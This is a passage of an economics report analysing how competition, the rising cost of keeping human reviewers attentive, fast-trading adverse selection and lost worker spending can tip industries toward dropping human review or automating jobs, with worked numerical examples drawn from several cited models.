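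A rival's announcement could change expectations in this way. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of them unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His announcement was about jobs, so it doesn't show whether people still check Block's automated decisions. A competitor might take such a statement either as news about what other firms will do or as news that AI saves more money than the competitor had thought. The second interpretation raises the perceived s and would encourage automation even in an industry where β was zero.

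### Reliable AI and the price of attention

An industry can also approach a tipping point gradually, without any single event. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School (2025) describe a mechanism that could cause this, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, reviewers of a reliable system spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them attentive rises as the system improves. A company may then limit its use of advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or drop the oversight and accept occasional failures.

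Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a fraction e of the errors. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays R for each correct result. Raising e increases the chance of a correct result by only p times the increase in e, so the reviewer's best choice is e = pR. To have 80% of errors caught, the employer must set R = 0.8/p, which rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

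| AI error rate | Pay per correct result needed for 80% detection | Reviewer's cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.32 |

The work is equally tiring in every row, but a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time in the first row and 99.9% in the last, and so loses very little by not checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this extends beyond paying a fixed sum per correct answer. If pay is linear in the number of correct answers and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Other schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, can slow the growth, but if pay depends only on measured accuracy, the amount needed still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

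Human review, as defined here, requires a person who actually checks the decisions, so the saving from dropping review, s, includes the cost of keeping that person attentive. Suppose, for illustration, that s = 1.6 + 0.02/p, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, s is 2, and almost every lender reviews. At 2%, s is 2.6, and the automated share is still only about 1%. At 1.3%, s is about 3.14, which is past the fold, and the industry flips to automation.

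Better AI also makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, which lowers r and moves the industry in the same direction. That part of the drift reflects a real decline in the need for review. Bastani and Cachon's point applies where errors are rare but expensive enough that the company would still want someone to look for them. Their argument concerns a single firm and its employees, whereas β represents competition between firms. Without competition, firms would drop review one by one as each found it too costly.

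Other costs could change in a similar way. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models the cost of training an AI system as shared among its users, so the cost per task falls as more organisations deploy it. The paper links this to possible cascades of adoption across an industry. Since the saving depends on how many rivals automate, it belongs in β, not s. *The Institutional Window* (2026) adds that, as AI becomes more reliable, people must handle a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skills.

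As a possible remedy for the rising price of attention, Yin and colleagues propose planting a few cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Effort then depends on the frequency of planted cases and the size of the bonus, and no longer on p. In the calculation above, planting errors in 5% of cases with a bonus of 16 gives a detection rate of 80%, at an expected bonus cost of 0.64 per case, however good the AI is. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past.

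They developed the scheme for labelling data, and their experiments combined real survey and protein data with assumed responses to pay, so it is uncertain how actual reviewers would behave. Lending is also difficult because the employer must know the right answer to a planted case, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could still plant applications with a misread income or a mistaken identity. If that worked, s would level off as the AI improved, and the industry might never reach the fold.

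### Would anyone see it coming?

An industry near the fold recovers slowly from small disturbances. At s = 2, only 3% of a disturbance remains after one round. At s = 3.1, 78% remains, and the disturbance takes about nine rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size. Scientists who study lakes, fisheries and the climate call this critical slowing down. If small shocks keep arriving as the industry nears the fold, the automated share should stray further from its equilibrium, and each reading should resemble the previous one more closely. A regulator could in principle watch for these two signs by tracking the share's variance and autocorrelation.

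The variance gives a late warning in the lending example. For shocks of constant size, it is proportional to 1/(1 − λ²), where λ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one round. It is only a third higher at s = 3 than at s = 2, though the tipping point has dropped from 50% to 18%. Autocorrelation changes more, from about 0.03 to 0.5, but an estimate from 20 readings has a standard error of about 0.2, and lenders that reviewed their policies once a year would take 20 years to produce that many. In an industry of 100 lenders, only about four drop review as the low equilibrium moves from its level at s = 2 to its level at s = 3. Misclassifying two or three firms, which is likely when companies describe rubber stamps as human review, would obscure the signal.

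*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) lists three kinds of jump that give no such signal: a large push from outside, a chance fluctuation that carries the system across the boundary, and a condition that changes too quickly to leave a gradual trend. The vendor's update is a push from outside, the court ruling changes costs overnight, and an announcement that changes expectations is also sudden. Of the cases above, only the slow rise in the price of attention gives the method a reasonable chance of working.

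Even then, faster change can shorten the warning time. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, a 2021 laboratory study, examined a heated system that breaks into loud, self-sustained sound oscillations. It found that the time between warning and transition shrank as the experimenters changed the controls faster. The signals gave no false warnings when the controls stayed fixed. That transition is of a different mathematical type from a fold, and experimenters can record pressure continuously and repeat the run, but they can do neither with an industry.

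False alarms are a serious problem when there is only a single record. Boettiger and Hastings found that error rates for common indicators can be severe even under favourable assumptions, and noted that earlier work had tested warning signals mainly on systems already known to be approaching a transition. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows how this practice can mislead: in simulations of systems that collapsed purely by chance, variance and autocorrelation often rose beforehand, much as they would before a fold. Someone who searched the history of industries that had lost human review could find the same pattern even if no fold had been near. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slowing recovery of hive temperature did not provide a usable warning of collapse in honey bee colonies.

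Researchers have had more success where they could compare many similar cases. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, tested Schelling's account of neighbourhood change with US census data from 1970 to 2000. In most cities, white residents left in a tipping-like pattern, with tipping points at minority shares between 5% and 20%. The researchers could look for a break in the trend across a city's many neighbourhoods, but a national lending industry has only one history to study. Regional markets might provide some comparisons if lenders set their review policies locally.

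For a single industry, measuring the slope may be more useful than waiting for its effects. A regulator could ask lenders how large a saving would persuade them to drop review, and how that figure would change if a few more competitors had already dropped it. The replies would give rough estimates of how many lenders are close to the margin and how strongly they respond to rivals, and therefore of whether βf is near 1. Lenders may not know their own thresholds, or may have reasons to misreport them, but even a rough count of firms near the margin provides information that a flat automated share does not.

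## Automated trading: investing in speed because others have it

In the lending examples, the value of β, the pressure from rivals, was assumed. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011), in *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, derived a comparable pressure from how a stock market sets prices. In their model, financial institutions choose whether to buy technology for very fast trading. As more of them buy it, the gain from buying can shrink or grow, depending mainly on one parameter.

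High-frequency traders use computers to read market data and send orders within tiny fractions of a second. *Is Trading Fast Dangerous?* (Foucault and Moinas, 2018) reports that a microwave signal takes 8.02 milliseconds to travel between exchanges near Chicago and New York, close to the physical minimum of about 7.9. It also cites an estimate that high-frequency traders account for roughly 55% of trading volume in US shares. At that speed, nobody can check an order before it takes effect, so an institution that competes this way gives up human review of individual trades.

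### Trading with someone who knows more

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for 100 just as good news about the company comes out. A fast trader buys before the dealer can raise the price, and the dealer loses money. The dealer can't distinguish this buyer from one who wants the share for other reasons, so it charges every buyer a little more to cover such losses. This is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer open to everyone attracts the people who know its price is wrong.

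In the model, news makes a share worth either µ + ε or µ − ε, with equal probability. Private factors such as taxes or regulation also raise or lower the share's value to each institution by δ, again with equal probability. A fast institution learns the news before it trades and always finds a trading opportunity. A slow institution trades without the news and finds an opportunity with probability ρ. Becoming fast costs C. Dealers compete until they break even, so a buyer pays the share's expected value given that somebody wants to buy it.

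Biais and colleagues focus on cases where δ is more than half of ε but less than ε, so news moves the value by more than private reasons do. If private reasons matter more than news, there is an equilibrium in which every trade takes place at µ and fast traders harm nobody.

One of their examples uses ε = 1, δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9. Suppose 50 of 100 institutions are fast. A fast institution buys if the news is good and it also has a private reason to buy, which happens a quarter of the time, so fast institutions place 12.5 buy orders on average. Half of the slow institutions want to buy and 90% of those find an opportunity, which makes 22.5 orders. About 36% of buy orders therefore come from institutions that know the news is good, while the rest carry no information. Dealers charge 0.36 above µ. With α for the fraction of institutions that are fast, this markup is

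m = αε / (α + 2(1 − α)ρ).

Sales work the same way in reverse, with sellers receiving m less than µ.

### Why the gap can widen

A fast institution trades half the time, when its news and its private reasons agree, and earns ε + δ − m on each trade. A slow one trades with probability ρ and earns δ − m. Their expected profits, before the cost of the technology, are

φ = ½(ε + δ − m) for a fast institution, and ψ = ρ(δ − m) for a slow one.

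Both φ and ψ fall as α rises, because a larger share of fast traders means a larger markup. Investment depends on the gap between φ and ψ, and the gain from becoming fast is D(α) = φ − ψ − C.

| Fast share α | Markup | Fast profit φ | Slow profit ψ | Gap, ρ = 0.9 | Gap, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
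| 80% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

(The markup and both profits are for ρ = 0.9.)

When the markup rises by 0.01, a fast institution loses 0.005 on average because it trades half the time, while a slow one loses 0.009 because it trades 90% of the time. If a slow institution trades with probability ρ, the gap between their average profits changes by ρ − ½ for each unit of markup. Investments in speed are strategic complements if ρ is above one half, because the gap then widens, and substitutes if ρ is one half or less, because the gap never widens.

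These two profit formulas apply only over a middle range, when between 17% and 94% of institutions are fast if ρ = 0.9. Below 9%, the markup is so small that fast institutions trade on every piece of news, whatever their private reasons. They then trade more often than slow ones and lose more when the markup rises, so investments are substitutes even with a high ρ. Between 9% and 17%, the profit gap stays constant.

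Above 94%, slow institutions stop trading. In slides also titled *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2012), Biais and colleagues attribute the complementarity to this crowding out. The formulas differ slightly from that explanation. The gap widens while slow institutions are still trading, on ever worse terms. It drops from 0.50 to 0.45 when they leave, because dealers then know that every buyer has good news and charge the full ε.

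The parameter ρ measures how well an institution can find trades without the technology. When ρ is high, speed does little to help it find trades and mainly lets it get news first; at ρ = 1, getting news first would be the only benefit. So the pressure to keep up with others appears when speed does least to help buyers and sellers find each other.

### None, all or a share in between

Suppose all institutions are the same size and becoming fast costs 0.3. If nobody else is fast, the technology brings in 0.19, so nobody buys it. If everybody else is fast, it brings in 0.45, so everybody does. The tipping point is at 55%. The outcome depends on the cost:

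| Cost C, with ρ = 0.9 | What institutions do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | All become fast, whatever the others do |
| Between 0.19 and 0.45 | All stay slow or all become fast |
| Above 0.50 | All stay slow, whatever the others do |

In the top row the institutions are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would earn 0.81 if all stayed slow, but becoming fast is a dominant strategy, so all become fast and each earns 0.45 minus the cost. As with cheaper automation in lending, a lower cost first reduces the tipping point, from 55% at a cost of 0.3 to 24% at 0.2, and then removes it. Removing it turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

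Biais and colleagues also let institutions differ in size, measured by the number of markets in which they trade. The technology costs the same for all, so larger institutions can spread the cost over more trades and are the first to become fast. In their example, the largest institution is active in 10 markets and the smallest in about 8. At a cost of 2, the largest would gain only 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 by being the only fast one, so it is an equilibrium for none to invest. If all the others were fast, even the smallest would gain about 3.7, so it is also an equilibrium for all to invest. A third equilibrium lies between these two, with investment at 28.5%.

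Raising the cost to 2.5 moves this middle equilibrium up to 48.3%. The middle equilibrium is unstable, as Biais and colleagues note in the slides. It is the tipping point, so raising it makes it harder for fast trading to spread. In the 2011 draft, they instead interpret the increase as a sign that more expensive technology could lead to more fast trading.

With these sizes, ρ must exceed about 0.70, not just one half, before "none" and "all" can both be equilibria at the same cost. In another example, with ρ = 0.6 and a cost of 4.145, Biais and colleagues find equilibria only at 6% and 86%. By their formulas, the lower one is stable and the upper one is a tipping point with no equilibrium above it. Beyond 86%, fast trading would grow to about 92%, where slow institutions quit and the advantage of speed drops.

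*Liquid Speed* (2019), a later paper on trading technology, points out that this model assumes an institution is either fast or slow and pays for speed before trading starts. *Liquid Speed* instead lets traders buy speed as they need it. Both assumptions affect how literally to take the tipping point. Once its equipment is paid for, a fast institution always earns more than a slow one, so no institution would switch that equipment off. If the fast share were below the tipping point, it would shrink only as equipment came up for replacement.

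The other assumption is that, when institutions decide whether to invest, they expect the market to settle on the trading equilibrium that is best for them. For any fast share above zero, the market can also freeze. If dealers expect only informed buyers, they charge the full ε, and everyone without good news stays away, which confirms the dealers' expectation. In the October 2011 version, Biais and colleagues offered this kind of multiplicity as an interpretation of the "flash crash" of May 2010. In a frozen market the gap would be 0.45 at any fast share, so investments would be neither complements nor substitutes.

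### Too much speed

If speed costs 0.3, each institution earns 0.81 when all are slow and 0.15 when all are fast. The cost of speed accounts for 0.3 of the 0.66 difference, and lost trades account for the rest. Profits from early news are transfers from other traders, so the market as a whole gains only when shares pass to institutions with private reasons to hold them. Institutions make 90% of these trades when all are slow but only half when all are fast, because an institution whose news conflicts with its private reasons doesn't trade.

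Biais and colleagues judge the outcome by the sum of all institutions' profits. In the draft, the best amount of fast trading is zero whenever ρ is above one half. When ρ is lower, some fast trading can be worthwhile because slow institutions miss so many trades, but there is usually too much of it. With ρ = 0.3 and a cost of 1.6, for example, every institution becomes fast, although the best share would be 56%. An institution that gains almost nothing from being fast could stay slow and the others would benefit from a smaller markup, but it has no reason to consider their gain.

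Overinvestment therefore occurs with substitutes as well as with complements, so finding it in a market is no evidence of complementarity.

The condition on ρ and the numbers above come from the 2011 draft, and the work changed before publication. The abstract of the 2013 version, by then titled *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, still describes "investment waves" in which institutions buy the technology just to keep up. The abstract of the 2015 journal article, which has the same title, is about overinvestment and its remedies and doesn't mention waves or complements. The best level of speed also changed. In Foucault and Moinas's account of the article, it is generally above zero because traders are impatient and benefit from trading sooner.

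### A ban, a slow market or a tax

Biais and colleagues opposed a ban from the start. In the draft they suggested a tax on investment in speed, such as co-location, where traders pay to put their computers next to the exchange's. They also suggested that exchanges let slow traders refuse to trade with fast ones, and argued that a separate market closed to fast traders would restore the best outcome.

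In the 2015 article, a complete ban on fast trading does worse than offering two kinds of market, one that admits fast traders and one that excludes them. A single kind of market open to both fast and slow traders does best when combined with a Pigovian tax, which charges investors for the harm they do to others. Neither remedy is easy to apply. According to the 2012 slides, a fast trader can enter a slow market by hiding behind a broker, and a tax in one country may just send fast traders to another.

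Complementarity also affects how long a tax has to last. In the example with equal sizes and a cost of 0.3, a tax slightly above 0.2 would make new investment unprofitable at any fast share. Once the share had fallen below 55%, as institutions chose not to replace their fast technology, the government could abolish the tax and the share would keep falling. If the technology cost only 0.1, the tax would have to be permanent, because every institution would invest again as soon as it ended.

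Budish, Cramton and Shim would instead change the market's rules. Exchanges would collect orders and match them in one batch at fixed intervals, such as every second, so arriving a few microseconds earlier would seldom matter. In their model, which Foucault and Moinas compare with their own, speed has no social value, so any spending on it is excessive.

### Rain over the microwave towers

There is reasonable evidence for the first step of the argument, that fast trading increases adverse selection. Rain weakens microwave signals. Foucault and Moinas cite a study by Shkilko and Sokolov, which found that rain between Chicago and New York reduced adverse selection in funds traded in New York. Another study found a similar drop after US regulators banned a form of direct access to exchanges that had let some fast traders bypass their brokers' checks.

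The effect of faster trading depends on who becomes faster, however. When the New York Stock Exchange gave the traders who post prices quicker information about the order book, adverse selection fell because they could withdraw outdated offers in time. Dealers in the model cannot do this, so the model probably overstates the harm in a market where dealers buy speed too.

None of these studies measures whether the gap between fast and slow profits widens as more traders become fast. That depends on ρ, and in 2018 Foucault and Moinas knew of no direct estimate of how much speed helps traders find each other. The 2011 draft proposes checking whether the pace at which banks equip new trading desks for automated trading accelerates as the number of such desks grows. Acceleration would be weak evidence, since falling costs could also cause it even if banks did not influence each other.

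### From trading to lending, pricing and hiring

One can try to work out β for any other industry with the same method, but the result for share trading carries over less well because it depends on features that most AI decisions lack.

Lenders also face adverse selection. If automated lenders accept the safest applicants within minutes, a lender that takes three days per file may be left with applicants the others refused. Its losses would rise more than a fast lender's, which would make β positive. But the slow lender is less exposed than a slow trader. It knows who is applying, can ask for more documents and can refuse, whereas a dealer in the model must quote one price to anonymous buyers. Its reviewers may also notice things the software misses, which would make it better informed than the automated lenders.

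Speed also matters less in lending than in trading. A borrower can often wait a day, and a lender can use AI to gather documents and draft the decision while a person still makes the final check. A trader competing over microseconds has no time for a person to check each trade.

The model also leaves out the pressure shown in this report's opening table, where a lender with review lost applicants to a faster rival. Biais and colleagues hold ρ fixed, so slow institutions find as many trading opportunities as before, but on worse terms. Their result is therefore not evidence that automated rivals take customers away. If ρ fell as others became fast, the gap between fast and slow institutions would widen for that reason too.

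A shop whose staff review prices once a week may lose sales to rivals whose software changes prices every hour. This is ordinary competition, because the shop's customers rarely know more than the shop does about what its goods are worth. A bookmaker whose odds lag behind a football match is much closer to the trading model, because the people most eager to bet are those who have just seen a goal that the odds don't yet reflect.

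An employer that takes weeks to read applications may likewise lose the strongest candidates to other offers. How much this hurts the employer depends on whether candidates who prefer it will wait, and on how well it can identify good people in interviews with those who remain.

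## Lost wages and lost demand: coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

A company that replaces some of its staff with AI saves their wages, but the people who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other companies. Two papers model this effect, and the resulting games differ. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) finds that automating can become more profitable as more firms do it, which can give a local economy two stable states. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds that each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do, so firms end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

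Both papers are about how many people a firm employs, not who checks its decisions. A firm could keep its whole staff and still automate its decisions, or lay off most of its staff and keep a few reviewers with real authority. The results therefore apply to human review only to the extent that reviewers lose their jobs along with other workers.

### Renting AI, employing a team

The "big push" is an older theory of why some poor countries fail to industrialise. A modern factory has high fixed costs and needs many customers. Its workers spend their wages on other factories' goods, so each factory may be profitable only if many others open too. Cooper and John counted such demand links between sectors as one source of strategic complementarity.

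Banerjee and Wang point out that with generative AI, the developer, rather than the firm using the model, pays the fixed cost of training it. A law office or design studio pays by use, so it spends little on the model when it has few orders, but it still has to pay its human team.

In their model, a firm with a full team employs n people at a wage w, while an automated firm has replaced a fraction d of them. For each unit of local market size M, a firm with a full team earns p before payroll and an automated firm earns κ less. Profits are therefore pM − wn with the full team and (p − κ)M − (1 − d)wn without it, and the gain from automating is

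D = dwn − κM.

The first term is the payroll the firm saves, and the second is what it loses because customers value the customisation, checking and accountability that people provide.

The choices of other firms matter because their payrolls feed the market. Workers spend a fraction μ of their wages on local services, and the rest of the demand comes from elsewhere. Suppose for now that the wage is fixed, and measure everything in multiples of a full payroll. If q is the size of the market when every firm keeps its team, the market shrinks to q − μda when a share a of firms is automated, so

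D(a) = d − κq + κμda.

This has the form s − r + βa from the lending example, where the saving s is d, the cost r is κq and the pressure β is κμd. β comes entirely from the difference in what firms lose when the market shrinks. Every firm loses money, but a firm with a full team loses more because it earns κ more on each unit of demand.

Banerjee and Wang's central values are q = 2.61, μ = 0.61 and κ = 0.15. Take a firm with a full payroll of $1 million that could replace 37.5% of its team. Automating would save it $375,000 and cost it $150,000 for each $1 million of market size, so it prefers to keep the team whenever the market exceeds $2.5 million. If every firm keeps its team, the market is $2.61 million and keeping the team pays $16,500 more. If every firm automates, the market is $2.38 million and automating pays $17,800 more. The market passes $2.5 million when 48.1% of firms have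 automated, which is the tipping point. (Banerjee and Wang track the human share, so they give this point as 0.519.)

Each firm in this model is the only one in its service sector, so the firms are not rivals in the usual sense. A law office's choice depends on what accountants, designers and everyone else in town have done, so an agreement among law firms alone would protect only a small part of the demand.

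### A band three points wide

As in the lending example, where D starts and ends determines whether it is stable for every firm to keep its team, for every firm to automate, or both. At a fixed wage, both are stable only if d is between κq/(1 + κμ) and κq, which are 35.9% and 39.2% at the central values.

| Share of team displaced, d | D if no others automate (% of payroll) | D if all others automate (% of payroll) | Tipping point | Stable states |
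|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −4.15 | −0.95 | None | All keep their teams |
| 36% | −3.15 | +0.14 | 96% | Both |
| 37.5% | −1.65 | +1.78 | 48% | Both |
| 39% | −0.15 | +3.42 | 4% | Both |
| 40% | +0.85 | +4.51 | None | All automate |

A rise of five percentage points in the share of a team that AI can displace moves the economy from certain use of human teams to certain automation. In Banerjee and Wang's examples, human teams are the only equilibrium when AI displaces 4% or 16% of a team, and automating is the dominant strategy when it displaces 42%.

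The band is narrow because its upper limit exceeds its lower limit by only a fraction κμ, or about 9%. Both κ and μ are well below one, so their product is small. Other plausible inputs move the band much more than they widen it:

| Scenario | q | μ | κ | Displacement that gives two stable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low feedback | 2.43 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 18.7% to 19.4% |
| Central | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 35.9% to 39.2% |
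| High feedback | 3.15 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 55.1% to 63.0% |

These bands don't overlap. A technology that displaces 37.5% of a team leads to full automation in the low scenario, human teams in the high one, and either outcome in the central one.

The central value of q is the ratio of receipts to payroll in US professional, scientific and technical services, about $2.67 trillion to $1.02 trillion in 2022. Estimates of how many other local jobs a new job supports give a range for μ. The model's weakest assumption is the value of κ. Banerjee and Wang base its rough size on research into companies' markups, which doesn't measure how much more a firm earns from a customer when people do the work. With q and μ at their central values and 37.5% of the team displaced, two stable states exist only if κ is between about 0.144 and 0.157. Banerjee and Wang say the exercise illustrates the scale of this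 band and is not an estimate. They defend only the sign of κ, by pointing to services where customers pay for customisation or for someone to be accountable.

Differences between firms can also rule out multiple equilibria. In an extension by Banerjee and Wang, where keeping a team costs some firms more than others, multiple equilibria again require βf to exceed 1 somewhere. In the 37.5% case, β is 3.4% of payroll. If the extra costs follow a bell curve, a standard deviation above about 1.4% of payroll leaves a single equilibrium. Firms in the same town probably differ by more than that.

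### When wages fall too

Layoffs also push wages down, which makes a human team cheaper to keep. Let L be local employment and w′ the amount by which the wage falls for each job lost. Each lost job then has two effects on a firm that is deciding whether to automate:

- The local wage bill falls by w + Lw′, so the market shrinks by μ times that amount, and the earnings advantage of a full team falls by κμ(w + Lw′).
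- The payroll that the firm would save by automating falls by dnw′, because the dn people it would replace now cost less.

Automating remains a strategic complement if the loss of demand outweighs the cheaper payroll:

κμ(w + Lw′) > dnw′.

If the wage is fixed, w′ is zero and the condition always holds. Banerjee and Wang calculate how the central band shrinks as wages become more responsive. An elasticity of 0.15 means a 10% fall in local employment lowers the wage by about 1.5%.

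| Elasticity of the wage | Lower limit of d | Upper limit of d | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9% | 39.2% | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 36.5% | 39.2% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 37.2% | 39.2% | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 37.9% | 39.2% | 1.2 |

The upper limit does not change because it depends on the first firm to automate, which still faces the original wage. Above an elasticity of about 0.166, complementarity no longer holds across the whole band. By the same formulas, the band closes at about 0.23, where the loss of 39% of local jobs would lower pay by about 11%. At Banerjee and Wang's central values, then, a fairly modest fall in pay undoes the feedback, although they stress, correctly as a matter of theory, that flexible wages do not generally do so.

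New jobs have a similar effect. If displaced workers quickly recover half of their lost earnings in other local work, the band at a fixed wage narrows from 3.3 points to 1.7. Jobs in another city don't have this effect, because the workers who take them spend their earnings there.

### Defensive and offensive automation

The mechanism works only if κ is positive. Banerjee and Wang call automation defensive when a human team would earn more from each additional customer than automation would, but the firm automates because its market has become too small to cover the payroll. A design studio automates defensively if it would rather keep its designers but lets some go because its local clients have cut their budgets.

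Automation is offensive, with κ zero or negative, when the automated service gains at least as much from each new customer as the human one. One example might be a translation service that handles thousands of tiny jobs at once, which no human team could take on profitably. The gain from automating, d − κq + κμda, is positive at every automated share. When κ is negative, the gain falls as that share rises, because an automated firm has more to lose from a shrinking market. Lost demand can't create a tipping point in such a sector.

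When firms in an offensive sector (one where AI opens up new business) cut their payrolls, their former workers spend less at businesses in other sectors, such as a design studio. The studio then gains more from automating. Banerjee and Wang therefore expect that a wave of automation could begin in offensive sectors and spread to sectors where the case for automating is weaker. From the total amount of automation alone, it would be hard to tell which firms had wanted to automate and which had reacted to a smaller market.

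### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also start from the lost spending of displaced workers, but in their model N firms compete in one sector. Firm i has L tasks and automates a fraction xᵢ of them. A human task costs w and an AI task costs c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. It also removes ℓ of spending from the sector, where ℓ is the wage, less whatever income the worker recovers, times the share of income that workers spend in that sector. Competition divides the sector's revenue equally, so each firm loses ℓ/N for every task that any of them automates. Integrating AI becomes harder as a firm does more of it, at a cost of kxᵢ²/2. Compared with a sector without automation, firm i's profit changes by

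L[sxᵢ − (ℓ/N)(x₁ + … + x_N) − kxᵢ²/2].

Automating slightly more changes this at the rate L(s − ℓ/N − kxᵢ). The other firms' choices have dropped out. They lower firm i's profit, but by the same amount whether it automates a lot or a little, so they give it no reason to change course. If s exceeds ℓ/N, its best choice is

xᵢ = (s − ℓ/N)/k,

or everything, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a dominant strategy. If the firms could act together, they would count the whole loss ℓ and choose (s − ℓ)/k.

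In the paper's illustrative case, the AI costs 30% as much as a worker, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of their income in the sector. With the wage set to 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A firm with very many competitors bears almost none of ℓ, so it automates 0.7/k of its tasks, twice the cooperative rate of 0.35/k. If k is 1, a monopolist automates 35% of tasks, two competitors automate 52.5% each, seven automate 65% each, and a very large number automate 70% each. At 70%, each firm's profit is the same as it would be with no automation, but workers have lost income.

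The factor of two depends on integration being costly. If k is below 0.35, every firm automates everything, and so would a cartel, because replacing every worker is profitable even after the loss of demand.

With no integration costs, each firm automates everything or nothing, and the game can be a textbook prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms, A and B, have 100 tasks each, with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.6 and a demand loss of 0.5 per task. The table shows the change in each firm's profit compared with when neither automates, with A's change listed first.

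| | B keeps its people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its people** | 0, 0 | −25, +15 |
| **A automates** | +15, −25 | −10, −10 |

Automating leaves A 15 better off whether or not B automates (if B does, A loses 10 instead of 25), so D is constant and β is zero.

The two papers differ only in how much a lost customer costs a firm. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the cost is the same whether or not the firm has automated, because both kinds of firm receive equal shares of revenue, while in *The Reverse Big Push* it is higher if the firm still has its full team. Which model fits a given sector depends on whether firms that still have their full teams lose more when demand falls. A researcher could check this by comparing how margins at the two kinds of firm respond to a local downturn unrelated to AI.

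Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also relax two assumptions, so that a firm's gain from automating depends on what its rivals do. If AI produces more output per task than a person does, a firm that automates takes market share from the others. When more than two firms are already equally automated, that gain shrinks as rivals automate further. If wages fall as firms automate, the saving s shrinks, which also reduces the gain. Both changes make automation a strategic substitute. In both versions, firms still automate more than they would if they decided jointly, unless they all automate every task or wages fall almost to the cost of AI. Neither version has a second stable state in which firms keep their workers.

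### If everyone else held back

The games differ in whether a firm would keep its workers if it were certain that all the others would keep theirs. In Banerjee and Wang's central case it would, because automating alone would cost it 1.65% of payroll, whereas in the layoff trap it would not, because automating alone is always profitable.

In a coordination problem, a firm would keep its workers if it were certain that all the others would keep theirs, and would automate if it were certain that all the others had automated. The first condition alone is not enough to establish two stable states, because a firm might keep its workers whatever the others did.

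Falling profits can't distinguish a coordination problem from a prisoner's dilemma. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with shrinking profits, since a cost-saving technology would normally raise profits. That would be good evidence of lost demand. But Banerjee and Wang also find that, with fixed wages, every firm earns less in the automated state than in the human one, so the same pattern would appear in both games.

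The answers determine what an agreement can do. Suppose the firms in the central case all promise to keep their teams. Each then expects a market of 2.61 payrolls, in which its team pays for itself, so it keeps the promise out of self-interest, without enforcement. Even if a third of the firms broke their word, the rest would do better to keep their teams, because the tipping point is at 48%. But Banerjee and Wang show that expectations about later adopters can be enough to start a move in either direction.

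In the two-firm table, the same promise is worthless, because A gains 15 by breaking it whether or not it believes B. Hammond (2008) calls the version with many players, where following the rule that is best on average is strictly dominated, the isolation paradox. Hammond shows that cooperation can survive there if some players act as though their own choice influenced everyone else's, even though they know that it doesn't, but an industry agreement that relied on such behavior would be weak.

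Partial agreements restrain their members while they last. With seven firms and the illustrative values, a group of four that maximised its joint profit would automate 50% of tasks, against 65% for the firms outside. But the outsiders benefit from the stronger demand without giving anything up, so each member would do better by leaving the group. Firms that interact year after year might deter this by threatening to automate in return. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this would work, because rivals can't easily observe how much a firm has automated and the investment is hard to reverse, so retaliation comes too late to undo the harm. They argue for a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms. In the two-firm example the tax would be 25 per 100 tasks, which turns a firm's gain of 15 from automating into a loss of 10. A universal basic income would leave the gain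 at 15, because it raises a firm's sales equally whether or not the firm automates.

Progress in AI, like cheaper trading technology, can turn the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. At Banerjee and Wang's central values, this happens if the displaced share rises from 37.5% to 40%, as long as automated firms at least break even. An agreement that had held for years without enforcement would then start to fail, even though no firm had become less trustworthy.

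### Where the lost spending goes

The weakest assumption in *The AI Layoff Trap* is that the lost spending doesn't come back. The wages a firm saves go to someone else, and if that person spends them in the same sector, demand doesn't fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that owners spend much of their extra income on luxuries and assets instead of mass-market goods. In their illustrative case without integration costs, owners would have to spend half of the savings from automation in the sector to offset the lost demand. In the two-firm example, even spending all the savings there would not be enough, since each automated task saves 0.4 but removes 0.5 of demand.

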